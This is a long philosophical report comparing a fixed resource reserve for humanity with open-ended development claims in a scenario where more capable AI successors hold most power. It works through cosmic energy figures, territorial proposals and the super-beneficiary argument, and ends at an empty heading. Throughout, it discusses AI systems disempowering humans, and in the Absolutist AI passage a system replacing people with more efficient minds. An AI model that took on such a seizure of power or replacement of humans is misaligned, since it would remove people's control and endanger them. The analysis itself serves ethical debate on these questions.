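# A Fixed Reserve or Room to Develop: What Humanity Would Be Owed Beside More Capable AI Successors

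## The question and the quantities involved

What humanity would be owed beside more capable AI successors is a question in ethics and political philosophy. It arises if AI systems, or minds descended from them, become successors that exceed humans in ability and hold most of the world's power and resources, while humans go on living next to them. One answer is a static reserve, which guarantees people a place at about the present scale and gives them no claim to more. Another is an open-ended claim to go on developing, with no ceiling set in advance. There are also deferred claims to resources that humans cannot use yet and that someone holds for them until they can.

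*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes one version of the scenario. In it, AI systems care only slightly about human welfare. They have no practical use for people, and so no reason to make them suffer as a by-product, as factory farming does to animals. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable takes a very small part of the AI systems' resources. People live well on this small share of the available matter, but they lose out because it is capped. A given quantity of matter supports only so much computation, so no human can grow into a mind on the level of the strongest AI systems. In the very distant future, when resources run down everywhere, the human share runs down too.

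The essay presents this outcome as likely. One reader replied that the balance is fragile, because humans would go extinct if the AI systems valued them a little less and would have a real share of power if the systems valued them a little more. That disagreement is about forecasting, not about what humans would be owed. This report assumes the scenario throughout and does not assign it a probability.

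Population also stays at about its present level. If it could grow without limit, almost any share of resources would look too small, and the discussion would shift to the value of creating more lives. With a steady population, a larger human share means more for each person, and "development" means change in how people live, what they know and where they can go.

### What a claim to development could cover

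A claim to development could cover living standards, meaning health, lifespan, comfort and leisure. It could also cover enhancement of human bodies or minds beyond the present human range, knowledge (including the chance to find things out for oneself), and expansion beyond Earth.

These four quantities are easy to confuse because most of them have risen together in recent history. Over the last 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), global energy demand rose six-fold, the world economy grew 14-fold and average life expectancy rose from 47 to 74 years. But successors that controlled the world could grant humanity some of the four and refuse the rest.

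Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose that humans and other Earth life keep Earth and its surroundings, while the rest of the reachable cosmos goes to whatever produces the most moral value. Preservation in their sense "does not require complete stasis", and daily life could improve substantially. However, Earth life could not spread past the boundary. Baum and Owe also accept that future space missions and astronomy might face limits, so people may lose a little knowledge. They set aside the case in which humans merge with their machines, which leaves enhancement largely undecided.

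Baum and Owe collect several other combinations from fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans both live on Earth while disembodied minds run on hardware across the solar system, which is enhancement without expansion. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), advanced AI systems occupy Earth and the inner solar system and push humans further out. Those humans have expanded in a sense, but few people would call it development, because they were forced to leave.

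Physical limits also separate knowledge from expansion. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that less than 5% of the galaxies visible today could ever be affected by anything sent from Earth. Astronomers already study the rest without any prospect of going there, and a humanity confined to one planet could continue to do so. That humanity could also have excellent medicine and housing but lack permission to build a large telescope.

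The four also differ in how much matter and energy they would leave for the successors. Over the 75 years in the Energy Institute's figures, output per unit of energy a little more than doubled, which is fair evidence that living standards can rise faster than energy use. It is much weaker evidence that they can rise with no additional energy, because energy use grew six-fold over the same period, though part of that growth served a larger population. Among enhancements, a longer healthy life might need hardly any extra matter, while a mind to rival the successors would need a great deal. Expansion uses up matter and energy that the successors could use themselves.

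The best-known argument for a small human share appeals to super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. The argument is strongest against human claims that would use a lot of matter, and it gives little reason to deny people a cure for a disease, which would use little.

### Amount, fraction and rule

The human share is the matter, energy and space set aside for humans. An agreement could define it as an amount, as a fraction of the whole, or by a rule that adjusts the amount as circumstances change. All three can give the same number at first, so people could sign without noticing which one they had chosen.

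Suppose the total is 1,000 units and humans hold 10 of them. The total then grows a thousandfold, to 1,000,000. One example of a rule is that the human holding doubles each time the total grows tenfold.

| How the share is fixed | Human holding at the start | Human holding after growth | Part of the total after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Rule: doubles with each tenfold growth | 10 | 80 | 0.008% |
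| Fixed fraction of 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1% |

Under the fixed amount, nobody has less than before, but humanity's share of the total falls from one part in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. People lose nothing by this if they want the share only for food, shelter and medicine, but they lose almost everything if they want it for weight in negotiations or to bid against successors for things both want.

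The fixed fraction preserves humanity's relative position and gives each person a thousand times as much. People may have no use for most of it, and then the opportunity cost (the value lost by not putting a resource to its best other use) becomes hard to ignore.

The doubling rule is one of many possible rules, and most of the interesting ones respond to something humans do. For example, the human holding might double whenever people come to use most of what they have, up to a limit of 1% of the total. The holding would stay at 10 units if people were content with that, but could approach 10,000 if they kept finding uses for more. This avoids handing over resources that nobody uses. But somebody has to judge what counts as use, and in this scenario that would probably be a successor.

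The preference between a fixed amount and a fixed fraction may reverse in a distant future when resources dwindle, because a fixed amount protects people if the total shrinks, while a fixed fraction shrinks with it. Anyone who sets a fixed amount must also choose between a flow and a stock. A guaranteed flow of sunlight lasts as long as the Sun shines steadily, but a stock of fuel used at a constant rate eventually runs out.

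### The physical quantities

How much is at stake depends on how large the total could become. The natural starting point is present human energy use. The Energy Institute puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which works out at an average of about 19 trillion watts. (Ord uses an older and lower figure of 12 trillion. The difference is negligible beside the other quantities.)

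The International Astronomical Union (IAU), in *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), set standard values for the Sun and Earth that are close to the best measurements. The Sun's output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, and at Earth's distance each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight about 6,378 kilometres in radius. Multiplying the area of that disc by 1,361 gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 9,000 times the power humanity uses.

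Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion, while Baum and Owe cite a range from 100 billion to a trillion.

The largest relevant region is the affectable universe, Ord's name for the part of the universe that something sent from Earth could still reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating. The galaxies ahead of a light signal leaving Earth today recede faster and faster, so the signal makes less progress relative to them each year and approaches a limit that it never passes. On today's scale of distances, that limit is 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe has a much larger radius, 46.4 billion light years, because it depends on light that set out long ago, when everything was closer together. The affectable universe shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year,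 a loss of about three galaxies.

All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. Current measurements match that assumption to within about 10% on the relevant parameter. Ord warns that a substantially different kind of dark energy would change the limits.

Published counts of the galaxies within reach differ by a factor of almost five. Armstrong and Sandberg give 4.13 billion, the source of the 4 billion figure in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Ord calculates about 17.5 billion and rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

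Part of the gap comes from the assumed speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched at 99% of the speed of light and left to coast would have a maximum reach of about 13.3 billion light years, as the expansion of space gradually slowed it. Ord's limit is for light itself, and a sphere of that radius has nearly twice the volume of the probe's.

The rest comes mostly from which galaxies are counted. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies. Ord uses a density from Conselice and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications*, who include galaxies whose stars total as little as a million times the Sun's mass, the typical lower limit for nearby dwarf galaxies. Including these smaller galaxies gives somewhat more than twice as many in the same volume. Conselice and colleagues acknowledge that their total depends strongly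 on the minimum mass they choose.

Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* starts from a still higher number, about 2 trillion galaxies in the visible universe, which would leave some 120 billion within reach. Totals that large come from counting galaxies as they appear from Earth. We see the most distant ones as they were billions of years ago, before many of them merged. Ord counts galaxies as they are now and gets 400 billion for the observable universe.

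Ord's 20 billion is the best figure to use here. It reflects a limit that no technology could beat under known physics, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's count depends on the speed of the spacecraft, falling to 762 million for a launch at 80% of light speed and 116 million at 50%. Ord's figure is still an upper bound, since travellers would reach fewer galaxies than light does. A five-fold difference in the number of galaxies also does not mean a five-fold difference in resources, because many of the extra galaxies are small. Ord's 20 billion galaxies together give off only about a billion times the light of the Milky Way.

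| Quantity | Value | Power as a multiple of present human use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 1 | Energy Institute, converted to watts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W | about 9,000 | Calculated from IAU values |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 2 × 10¹³ | IAU |
| The Milky Way | about 250 billion stars; 4 × 10³⁷ W of starlight | about 2 × 10²⁴ | Armstrong and Sandberg for stars, Ord for starlight |
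| The affectable universe | about 20 billion galaxies; 10²¹ to 10²³ stars; 4 × 10⁴⁶ W of starlight | about 2 × 10³³ | Ord |

Starlight is a convenient measure, though it may understate the energy an advanced civilisation could use. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and that other processes, such as dropping matter into black holes, could release far more energy.

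At these sizes, it matters whether humans receive a fixed amount or a fraction. Suppose an agreement gives humans a fixed amount of energy equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth. They could use about 9,000 times as much energy as they do now, and if the successors went on to capture the starlight of the whole affectable universe, the human share would be about one part in 2 × 10²⁹ of it. Now suppose the agreement instead gives humans the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion, and applies the same fraction to everything the successors later acquire. Both agreements provide the same energy at signing. Once the successors have the whole affectable universe, the fraction gives humans a little under half as much energy as the starlight of the Milky Way, or about 10²⁴ times present human use, for a population no larger than today's.

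## Proposals for a fixed human reserve

Most proposals for a human reserve set aside a fixed territory, such as a planet or a galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* instead considers a split that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries. The territorial proposals differ enormously in the size of the territory and in whether people inside it could become more than human.

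The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested an early version in his book *Robot* (1998). As Baum and Owe summarise it, AI systems and enhanced humans would pursue their goals away from Earth, while regular humans would pursue their ambitions on it. Anyone who transforms themselves would have to leave, so the scheme fixes both the territory and the kind of being that may live there. Individuals can exceed this limit on human development by choosing enhancement, but the community on Earth cannot, because it loses every member who does. Leaving is a real option only if the successors, who hold everything beyond Earth, let the emigrants settle somewhere. Whether emigrants would keep any part of humanity's claim depends on the status of transformed humans.

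The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a far larger reserve in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers an AI system that does whatever is morally best, and supposes that pleasure is the only good. The system might then convert everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because running human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom's compromise, which the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom (2014) quotes and discusses, is to convert everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". Only the preserve's outer boundary would be fixed, so people inside it could still develop into posthumans.

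Bostrom thinks that someone who prefers this compromise can still give morality great weight, but Haggstrom disputes that. The compromise looks modest only to someone who measures moral losses as fractions, since it sacrifices about a billionth of the starlight within reach. In absolute terms, a hedonist would be giving up the pleasure that some 250 billion stars could support, for the sake of about 8 billion people.

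The Qualia Computing blog essay *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* describes a similar idea. Matter optimised for pleasure would spread through the cosmos but spare a negligible island, or archipelago, of minds. The boundary could lie around either the biosphere or the "realm of posthuman civilisation". In the second case, the size of the reserve would depend on how far posthumans had settled before the conversion began.

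*Sanctuary for Humans*, another online essay, proposes a promise to shelter everyone now alive indefinitely, perhaps by walling off the Earth. It argues that people who fear for their lives have a strong incentive to conclude that nothing should ever replace humanity, and that a guarantee of survival would let them consider the question honestly. As stated, the promise does not cover later generations.

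### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe develop their proposal, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, in much more detail. They begin with an imaginary genie that can rearrange the reachable cosmos as fast as physics permits but cannot do its own moral reasoning, so people must tell it what to aim for. They then ask whether humans should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect, if all humans would die as a result. They use the term "radical optimization" for rearranging matter to maximise some chosen value. The Binary avoids an all-or-nothing answer by allowing radical optimization only outside Earth and its vicinity.

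The proposal has three variables, and Baum and Owe leave all of them open:

- **The boundary.** It could enclose Earth and its surroundings, the Solar System or even the whole Milky Way. Between Earth's sunlight and the galaxy's starlight, the energy available to humans differs by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁰.
- **What to optimise outside.** The aim could be happiness, biodiversity or a mixture of values.
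- **What happens inside.** Humanity may change within some range of conditions, but it may not go extinct.

Most of the uncertainty about development comes from that last variable. Baum and Owe describe the possible improvements to life on Earth as "substantial but non-radical", which would presumably include a cure for cancer but not a mind that rivals the successors. They do not say who would set the range or whether people could widen it later.

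Baum and Owe defend the reserve mainly as a moral compromise. Supporters of optimisation lose the small region around Earth, and Earth life loses the opportunity to expand beyond it. Baum and Owe admit the second loss but consider it small, partly because Earth life has done so little outside the Solar System. They count five interstellar probes, plus astronomy.

Past use is a weak measure of the loss to people who have only just become able to take an opportunity. By the same reasoning, the Polynesians would have lost nothing if they had been denied the remote Pacific islands before they had ocean-going canoes.

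The point about fractions is much better. Earth is such a small part of the cosmos that preserving it would leave almost everything for optimisation. But Baum and Owe note that the same would be true of preserving the Milky Way. So the argument supports a generous boundary at least as well as a tight one, and gives no reason to fix the boundary permanently.

The loss of expansion also depends on what the optimisers pursue. Baum and Owe assume in a footnote that Earth life has no role in the optimisation. Owe has elsewhere defended filling the universe with ecosystems inspired by Earth's, in a chapter that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) presents in *Greening the Universe*. If ecological flourishing were the value to maximise, Earth life would spread through the cosmos as part of the optimisation, with or without humans.

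Baum and Owe's other main argument is political. People may disagree so strongly about what to do with the cosmos that they go to war over it, and the world had an estimated 13,400 nuclear weapons when Baum and Owe wrote. A division that both camps can accept would reduce that danger without forcing an outcome on anyone who objects to it. Baum and Owe concede that many of those affected, including future humans and the optimised beings themselves, could not take part in the agreement.

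That is a good reason for humans to agree on a division while they still control the decision, but it gives successors less reason to respect the division afterwards. Once the successors hold most of the power, a war between human factions no longer threatens the rest of the cosmos, so they need some other motive to keep the bargain.

The Binary is also a hedge against mistakes. If someone told an AI system to maximise happiness and it filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still have value. Baum and Owe point out that this works only if the failed system respects the boundary. They also mention postponing the whole decision, but do not evaluate it.

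They consider mixing the two populations, since successors could help solve problems on Earth. They prefer separation because they doubt that a shared Earth would remain substantially preserved, though they allow for a somewhat blurry boundary. They do not discuss how separation could limit human development. If the boundary blocked ideas as well as travel, people could lose access to medicine and knowledge that the successors could share very easily.

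In one variant, a provisional boundary could become permanent. The optimisers might discover better methods as they spread outward, but redoing the inner regions would mean replacing the earlier successors who live there. Baum and Owe suggest protecting those successors too, which would produce concentric rings, each with its own claim to be left alone. Humans would be surrounded by protected neighbours, so enlarging the human share later would require displacing them or taking territory beyond them.

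The preprint calls the case for the Binary strong but not definitive. The journal *Futures* published a version in April 2026 under Baum's name alone. In the *Publications* list on his website, Baum describes it as a rough proposal.

| Proposal | Human territory | Change allowed inside | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Earth | People who transform themselves must leave | The territory and the human form |
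| Bostrom | The Milky Way | People may become posthuman | The outer edge |
| Qualia Computing | The biosphere, or wherever posthumans live | Depends on which edge applies | The outer edge |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Perhaps Earth | Left open | The group of people protected |
| Baum and Owe | Earth and its vicinity, possibly up to the Milky Way | Change within some range | The outer edge and the limits of that range |

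### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

All of these proposals protect existing humans even where the same matter could support something better. Probably the best reason for doing so comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's 2011 essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. Cohen was a socialist, and the conservatism he defends is an attitude to valuable things that doesn't require preserving existing inequalities.

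Cohen claims that a valuable thing gives people a reason to keep that particular thing, beyond the amount of value it contains. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would destroy a good painting whenever the materials could make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has misunderstood what it is to value a painting. A large enough gain could still outweigh the reason to keep it.

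Cohen distinguishes this from personal valuing, which is attachment to something because of one's own connection with it. An old watch, for example, may matter only to the owner's daughter. If humanity mattered only in that way, humans would have a reason to preserve it, but successors might not. Cohen's main argument, by contrast, gives anyone who recognises something as valuable a reason not to replace it. Successors could not justify dismantling humanity just to make slightly better beings from the same atoms. Making enormously better beings might justify it, but Cohen's view does not specify how large a gain would be enough.

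Protecting a way of life is different from protecting the people who live it, as two cases show. The proposal in *Sanctuary for Humans* would protect everyone alive today but could let humanity end with them. A contributor to the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* described the reverse case, in which a very stingy successor could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems posing as humans to form the first society. According to the contributor, this would still preserve humanity's future.

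Cohen's argument implies that the restart is wrong, because every person who died was a particular valuable being and the new people would be replacements. The argument also applies to ways of life, since languages, institutions and traditions can be valuable particulars too. The sanctuary therefore falls short, because these would disappear when the last protected person died.

Conserving a way of life does not require keeping it unchanged. Many things worth conserving are activities, and some activities consist partly in producing something new. An orchestra that had to repeat last season's programme forever would lose much of what made it worth keeping, and a research tradition that could reach no new results would be over. If existing human science is valuable, conserving it means letting people continue to make discoveries.

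However, Cohen's argument gives people a claim to continue what they already do, and only a limited claim to more resources for doing it. It gives no reason to build a human city on Mars, because no such city exists yet. It could even count against later human expansion, since anything valuable the successors had already built beyond the boundary would also have a claim to protection. But it gives no reason to forbid expansion into unused resources when nothing of value would be destroyed.

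### How far minds could grow, and for how long

The cap on resources in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* would be important even if the reserve worked as intended and life inside it were excellent. In the essay, Vladimir Nesov argues that successors could easily fix almost every other defect, because good medicine and good government need little matter. They could not so easily give humanity a larger share, because matter is the one thing they are short of themselves. Nesov also uses "humanity" broadly, to include future minds that grow out of human civilisation even if they were never biological humans, and a cap on resources is most important for these minds.

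Nesov treats the matter that can be gathered around one star as a further limit on how far a mind can grow, because signals between the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years.

How much a fixed reserve would limit people depends on its size. If 8 billion people divided all the sunlight that reaches Earth, each would have about 22 million watts, roughly a million times the 20 watts that a human brain uses. That would allow a lot of growth, but each share would be only about one part in 2 × 10¹⁹ of the Sun's output. If they divided the starlight of the Milky Way, each would have the output of about 13 Suns. If signal delays confine a single mind to the surroundings of one star, Bostrom's preserve might let every person alive today grow about as far as any successor. Nesov's objection is therefore strong against a reserve the size of Earth but much weaker against one the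 size of a galaxy.

The cap also limits how long minds can last. In the very long period after the stars stop shining, people must live on a stock of energy. If *N* people each use power *P*, a stock of energy *E* lasts for a time

*T = E / (N × P)*.

With a steady population, doubling the power each mind uses halves the time the stock will last. A larger stock would allow larger minds, longer lives or some of both. With a fixed stock, people would eventually have to shrink or stop, as Nesov says.

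Nesov compares these losses with what humanity could have had by waiting. He suggests that humans might have taken 1,000 years before creating such powerful AI systems and then received far more of the cosmos. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, humanity would have lost only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach during that delay. This is a powerful argument for patience before successors exist, but it is less helpful for deciding what they owe afterward, because showing how much humanity gave up doesn't show that anyone must return it.

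Most replies to Nesov's essay discuss whether AI systems would grant humans any share. One reader compares leaving enough sunlight for Earth to a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars. The billionaire could easily afford it, but most people who would like the money never receive it. Others answer that humanity would attract more attention than one person asking for money, and that people do spend some of their resources on endangered species. A similar fraction of the successors' resources would be enough for humans to survive.

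The critics' reply, that people who depend on charity do not choose what they receive, is more important for human development. Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor, which may be worth something to the public, but the public did not choose it. Successors might similarly decide that storing everyone's brain scans counted as preserving humanity. A promise of "continued existence" would not rule that out, so an agreement would have to specify what people could do inside the reserve.

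Another reader, writing about AI systems, asks why intelligent beings should always want more when so many human traditions value sobriety and balance. The question applies to people as well. Someone content with a human life of ordinary length loses very little under Nesov's cap. But a reserve fixed for billions of years would suit its inhabitants only if every later generation were content too.

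## The argument from the successors' better use of resources

The main argument for freezing the human share is that successors could do much more good with whatever humans do not already use. It has four premises:

1. Successors get far more value than humans from each unit of resources.
2. Value adds up without diminishing, so the last galaxy that successors fill is worth as much as the first.
3. Each unit of resources should go wherever it adds the most value.
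4. Human interests beyond the present scale carry no special weight.

The conclusion is that humans should keep roughly what they have now and successors should have everything else.

### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" and describe nine ways a digital mind could become one.

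| What changes | Routes | How it raises well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a mind | Reproductive capacity; cost of living | Anyone with hardware can copy a mind quickly, and it needs no food, housing or medicine |
| The pace of life | Subjective speed | A mind lives through many years of experience in one calendar year |
| The quality of experience | Hedonic skew; hedonic range | Pleasure fills more of life, or becomes more intense than any human pleasure |
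| Wants | Inexpensive preferences; preference strength | Wants are easier to satisfy, or matter more to whoever has them |
| Accomplishment | Objective list goods and flourishing | Knowledge, friendship, virtue and achievement go beyond the human range |
| The size of a mind | Mind scale | Designers choose whatever size gives the most well-being for its cost |

The simplest case is the energy needed to stay alive. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

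The argument for a wider hedonic range is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few seconds, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers designing AI successors would not have to keep that imbalance.

Some of the other routes support the argument less. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so it doesn't produce much more experience per unit of hardware. Speed matters because it lets a single individual keep benefiting from additional resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them. Preferences that are easy to satisfy may even weaken a claim to resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. That mind already has what it wants, so it has no use for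 a galaxy, though someone could use the galaxy to make more minds like it.

An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that digital minds could produce most of the world's well-being just by being numerous, which would not be evidence that they use resources efficiently. It also asks for better evidence that digital minds would take fewer resources to maintain, and doubts that a mind that never tired of a pleasure could function or lead a balanced life.

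It then questions whether some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, since nobody knows how to compare intensity between individuals. One reader replied that engineers could start with a digital copy of a human brain and intensify its experiences in small steps, comparing each version with the last. That might show that the final version feels more pleasure than the original, but it would be much harder to show that it feels a thousand times more.

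*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed forecasters on what share of digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries, those with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. Respondents who doubted that super-beneficiaries would exist by then mentioned the breakthroughs required and the lack of any commercial reason to build them. These are good reasons to expect few super-beneficiaries in the first decade, but they have little bearing on a division of resources meant to last for billions of years.

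A larger gap in the premise is that successors need not be super-beneficiaries. They could be more capable and powerful than humans without feeling anything. Even successors with rich experiences might use a galaxy's resources for something nobody enjoys. The argument applies only to resources that they would turn into well-being.

The efficiency gap would also depend partly on the freeze. Shulman and Bostrom note that enhanced or uploaded people could enjoy some of the same goods as digital minds. An agreement that prohibited enhancement would keep people inefficient, and its supporters could then use that inefficiency to justify the agreement.

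### Whether value keeps adding up

Additional resources can lose value in two ways. The first is within a life, as when a person's tenth house adds less to their well-being than their first. This favours successors, because a steady human population can use more resources only by using more per person, while successors can create new minds that each start with no resources.

Returns may also diminish across the whole world, if the billionth happy life adds less to the world's value than the first. This can favour humans. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a theory of this kind, developed with Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026).

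MacAskill starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. On most theories of the value of populations, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as possible. He thinks a world containing many different excellent lives would be better, even if each were slightly less happy.

He pictures a colour wheel with a tiny light above each point. Each colour stands for a type of experience. When someone has an experience, current flows into the light above its colour and the lights nearby, with more current for greater well-being. The area gets brighter, but each further unit of current adds less brightness, and no point can exceed a maximum. The value of the world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones. In a toy version with nine colours, copies of a single life cannot bring the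 world's value above 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

The toy version uses the formula

*brightness = x / (x + 1)*,

where *x* is the current. A small extra amount of current then adds brightness at a rate of *1 / (x + 1)²*. Suppose human experiences have a current of 1 and the successors' experiences, in a separate part of the wheel, have a current of 99. The rates are 1/4 for humans and 1/10,000 for successors. If successors produce 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources, the next unit adds 0.1 with them and 0.25 with humans. It should go to humans, even though they are a thousand times less efficient.

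These numbers come from a toy case, and MacAskill wants the full theory to behave almost linearly until near-copies become extremely numerous. He mentions 10³⁶ copies as a possible halfway point to the maximum. The starlight of the affectable universe could power about 2 × 10⁴⁵ minds at the 20 watts of a human brain. Successors who filled it with copies of one experience would easily pass that halfway point, but with varied lives they could keep adding value for much longer. How much longer depends on how many types of experience are possible, which nobody knows.

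Human types of experience also have value under the theory, no matter who has them. Successors could produce similar experiences with fewer resources. If they had already simulated enormous numbers of human lives, real people would add very little value by continuing to live.

Real people's pain would then matter very little too. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) lists the cap on how much repeated suffering can matter as the theory's main downside. A critic on Forethought's newsletter adds that one tiny pleasure of a new type could justify taking bliss away from vast numbers of people, if others had already had enough bliss of that type. Anyone who thinks a person's agony matters just as much no matter how many others have suffered the same way should be reluctant to base the human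 claim on this theory.

Another possibility is to let value diminish with the total well-being of each group. Suppose the good that a group contributes is the square root of its well-being, and successors are *k* times as efficient as humans. If humans hold *H* and successors hold *S*, the total to maximise is

*√H + √(kS)*.

The best division gives successors *k* times as much as humans, so the human fraction is *1 / (1 + k)*. With *k* at 10,000, humans get about 0.01%. Humans get a fraction of the total rather than a fixed amount, so a freeze would be a mistake. But the result depends on what counts as a group. If successors formed a thousand equally efficient groups, the human fraction would fall by a factor of about a thousand.

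### Ownership, need and favouring one's own kind

Many moral theories reject the rule that resources should always go where they add the most value. Deontological theories, for example, give weight to duties and rights as well as results. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and forbid taking other people's. Under such theories, humans could keep what they own even if successors would use it better.

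Ownership is the most promising basis for a freeze, because it distinguishes what people have from what they want. Humans have a plausible claim to Earth and none yet to the Andromeda galaxy. But property rights normally come with a right to acquire more by fair means. If successors may claim an empty galaxy by settling it and humans may not, ownership alone cannot explain the difference.

Duties not to kill or replace people have a similar limit. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a case where the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. A system trained to maximise well-being might see replacing the humans as a great improvement. Designers could try to prevent this by training the system to act as if humans were more valuable. But the system might infer that human DNA is what matters, and then replace people with creatures that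 have human DNA and no feelings. The paper argues instead for an absolute duty not to kill or replace people, which the system could follow even if it believed that super-beneficiaries were worth more. That duty would keep humans alive, but it would give them no grounds for complaint if they were confined to their present scale forever.

Resources could also be divided according to need. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if a basic income were paid equally to humans and to rapidly multiplying digital minds, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections* replies that many states already pay disability benefits that people without disabilities cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair. Humans could likewise receive more than digital minds if they cost more to keep alive. This is a good argument for giving humans extra resources for food and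 medicine, but it gives little support to giving them a second star, which they would not need to survive.

A simpler reply might be that humans matter more to other humans. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. A parent has a special reason to feed their own child, and states are usually more generous to citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

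They suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The charge of prejudice is strongest in the case of uploaded people, who could be nearly identical to biological humans. Many successors would be very different from us, and treating them differently need not be prejudice, but a difference that made their needs weightier would not justify giving them less.

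Even if partiality is legitimate, it doesn't help humans much in this scenario. Successors hold most of the resources, so the allocation depends on their agent-relative reasons, which may favour other successors. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary on utilitarians in AI companies, defends "Eigenism", the view that care for others should depend on how closely connected they are to oneself. This view gives humans a reason not to hand over their resources while they still control them, but once successors have control, it could justify them in neglecting humans.

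Partiality would help if successors felt connected to humanity, perhaps because they had worked in human institutions or because people had designed them to protect human interests. Shulman and Bostrom think such a design could be defensible, though fixing a child's values in the same way would be controversial. They compare the resulting human privileges with the protection societies give to the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. If humans were protected as the rhinos are, they might get only a fixed reserve. Being treated like the elderly might be better, since pensioners often receive medical treatments that did not exist when they retired.

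### Why the argument supports a share of zero

The premises support much more than a freeze on humanity's resources. If successors make better use of the next unit of resources, they would also make better use of the units humans already have. The energy humanity uses today could run about a trillion minds at 20 watts each, or roughly 120 for every living person. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, everything should go to existing super-beneficiaries and that humanity should be left to die once it is no longer useful.

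Only the words "beyond the present scale" in the fourth premise prevent this, and none of the other premises justifies them. Without them, the argument could require sacrifices even before any successors exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the view that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has one-millionth of a human's capacity, together they would matter as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the present population.

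Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain common principles would radically lower humanity's priority, but one is tempted to accept that result and the other would rather change the principles. Someone who supports a freeze has already chosen to change them, by protecting humanity's current share.

They therefore need a separate reason to protect the present scale but nothing beyond it. A duty not to kill would protect survival, which might require much less than people use today. An appeal to need would protect a decent life, and the standard for a decent life has risen as medicine has improved. Cohen's conservatism protects particular valuable things, including activities that produce something new.

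The present scale is also an accident of timing. A freeze 75 years ago would have limited people to a small fraction of the energy they use today. The same argument could have been made then, and people would have had no better reason to accept it.

The best repair is to give human interests some extra weight while allowing for diminishing returns within each life. Suppose a person with resources *h* gets value *b* ln *h*, so that every doubling is worth the same amount. Let *N* be the number of people, *w* the extra weight on human interests and *v* the value that successors get from each unit. The best human holding is then

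*H = wbN / v*.

The total amount of resources does not appear in the formula, provided there is enough to go round, so humans should receive a fixed amount even if successors acquire a billion galaxies. This is a coherent argument for a ceiling, but *H* would equal the present scale only by coincidence. If people became better at turning resources into worthwhile lives, *b* would increase, and so would *H*.

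### Three ways to divide everything

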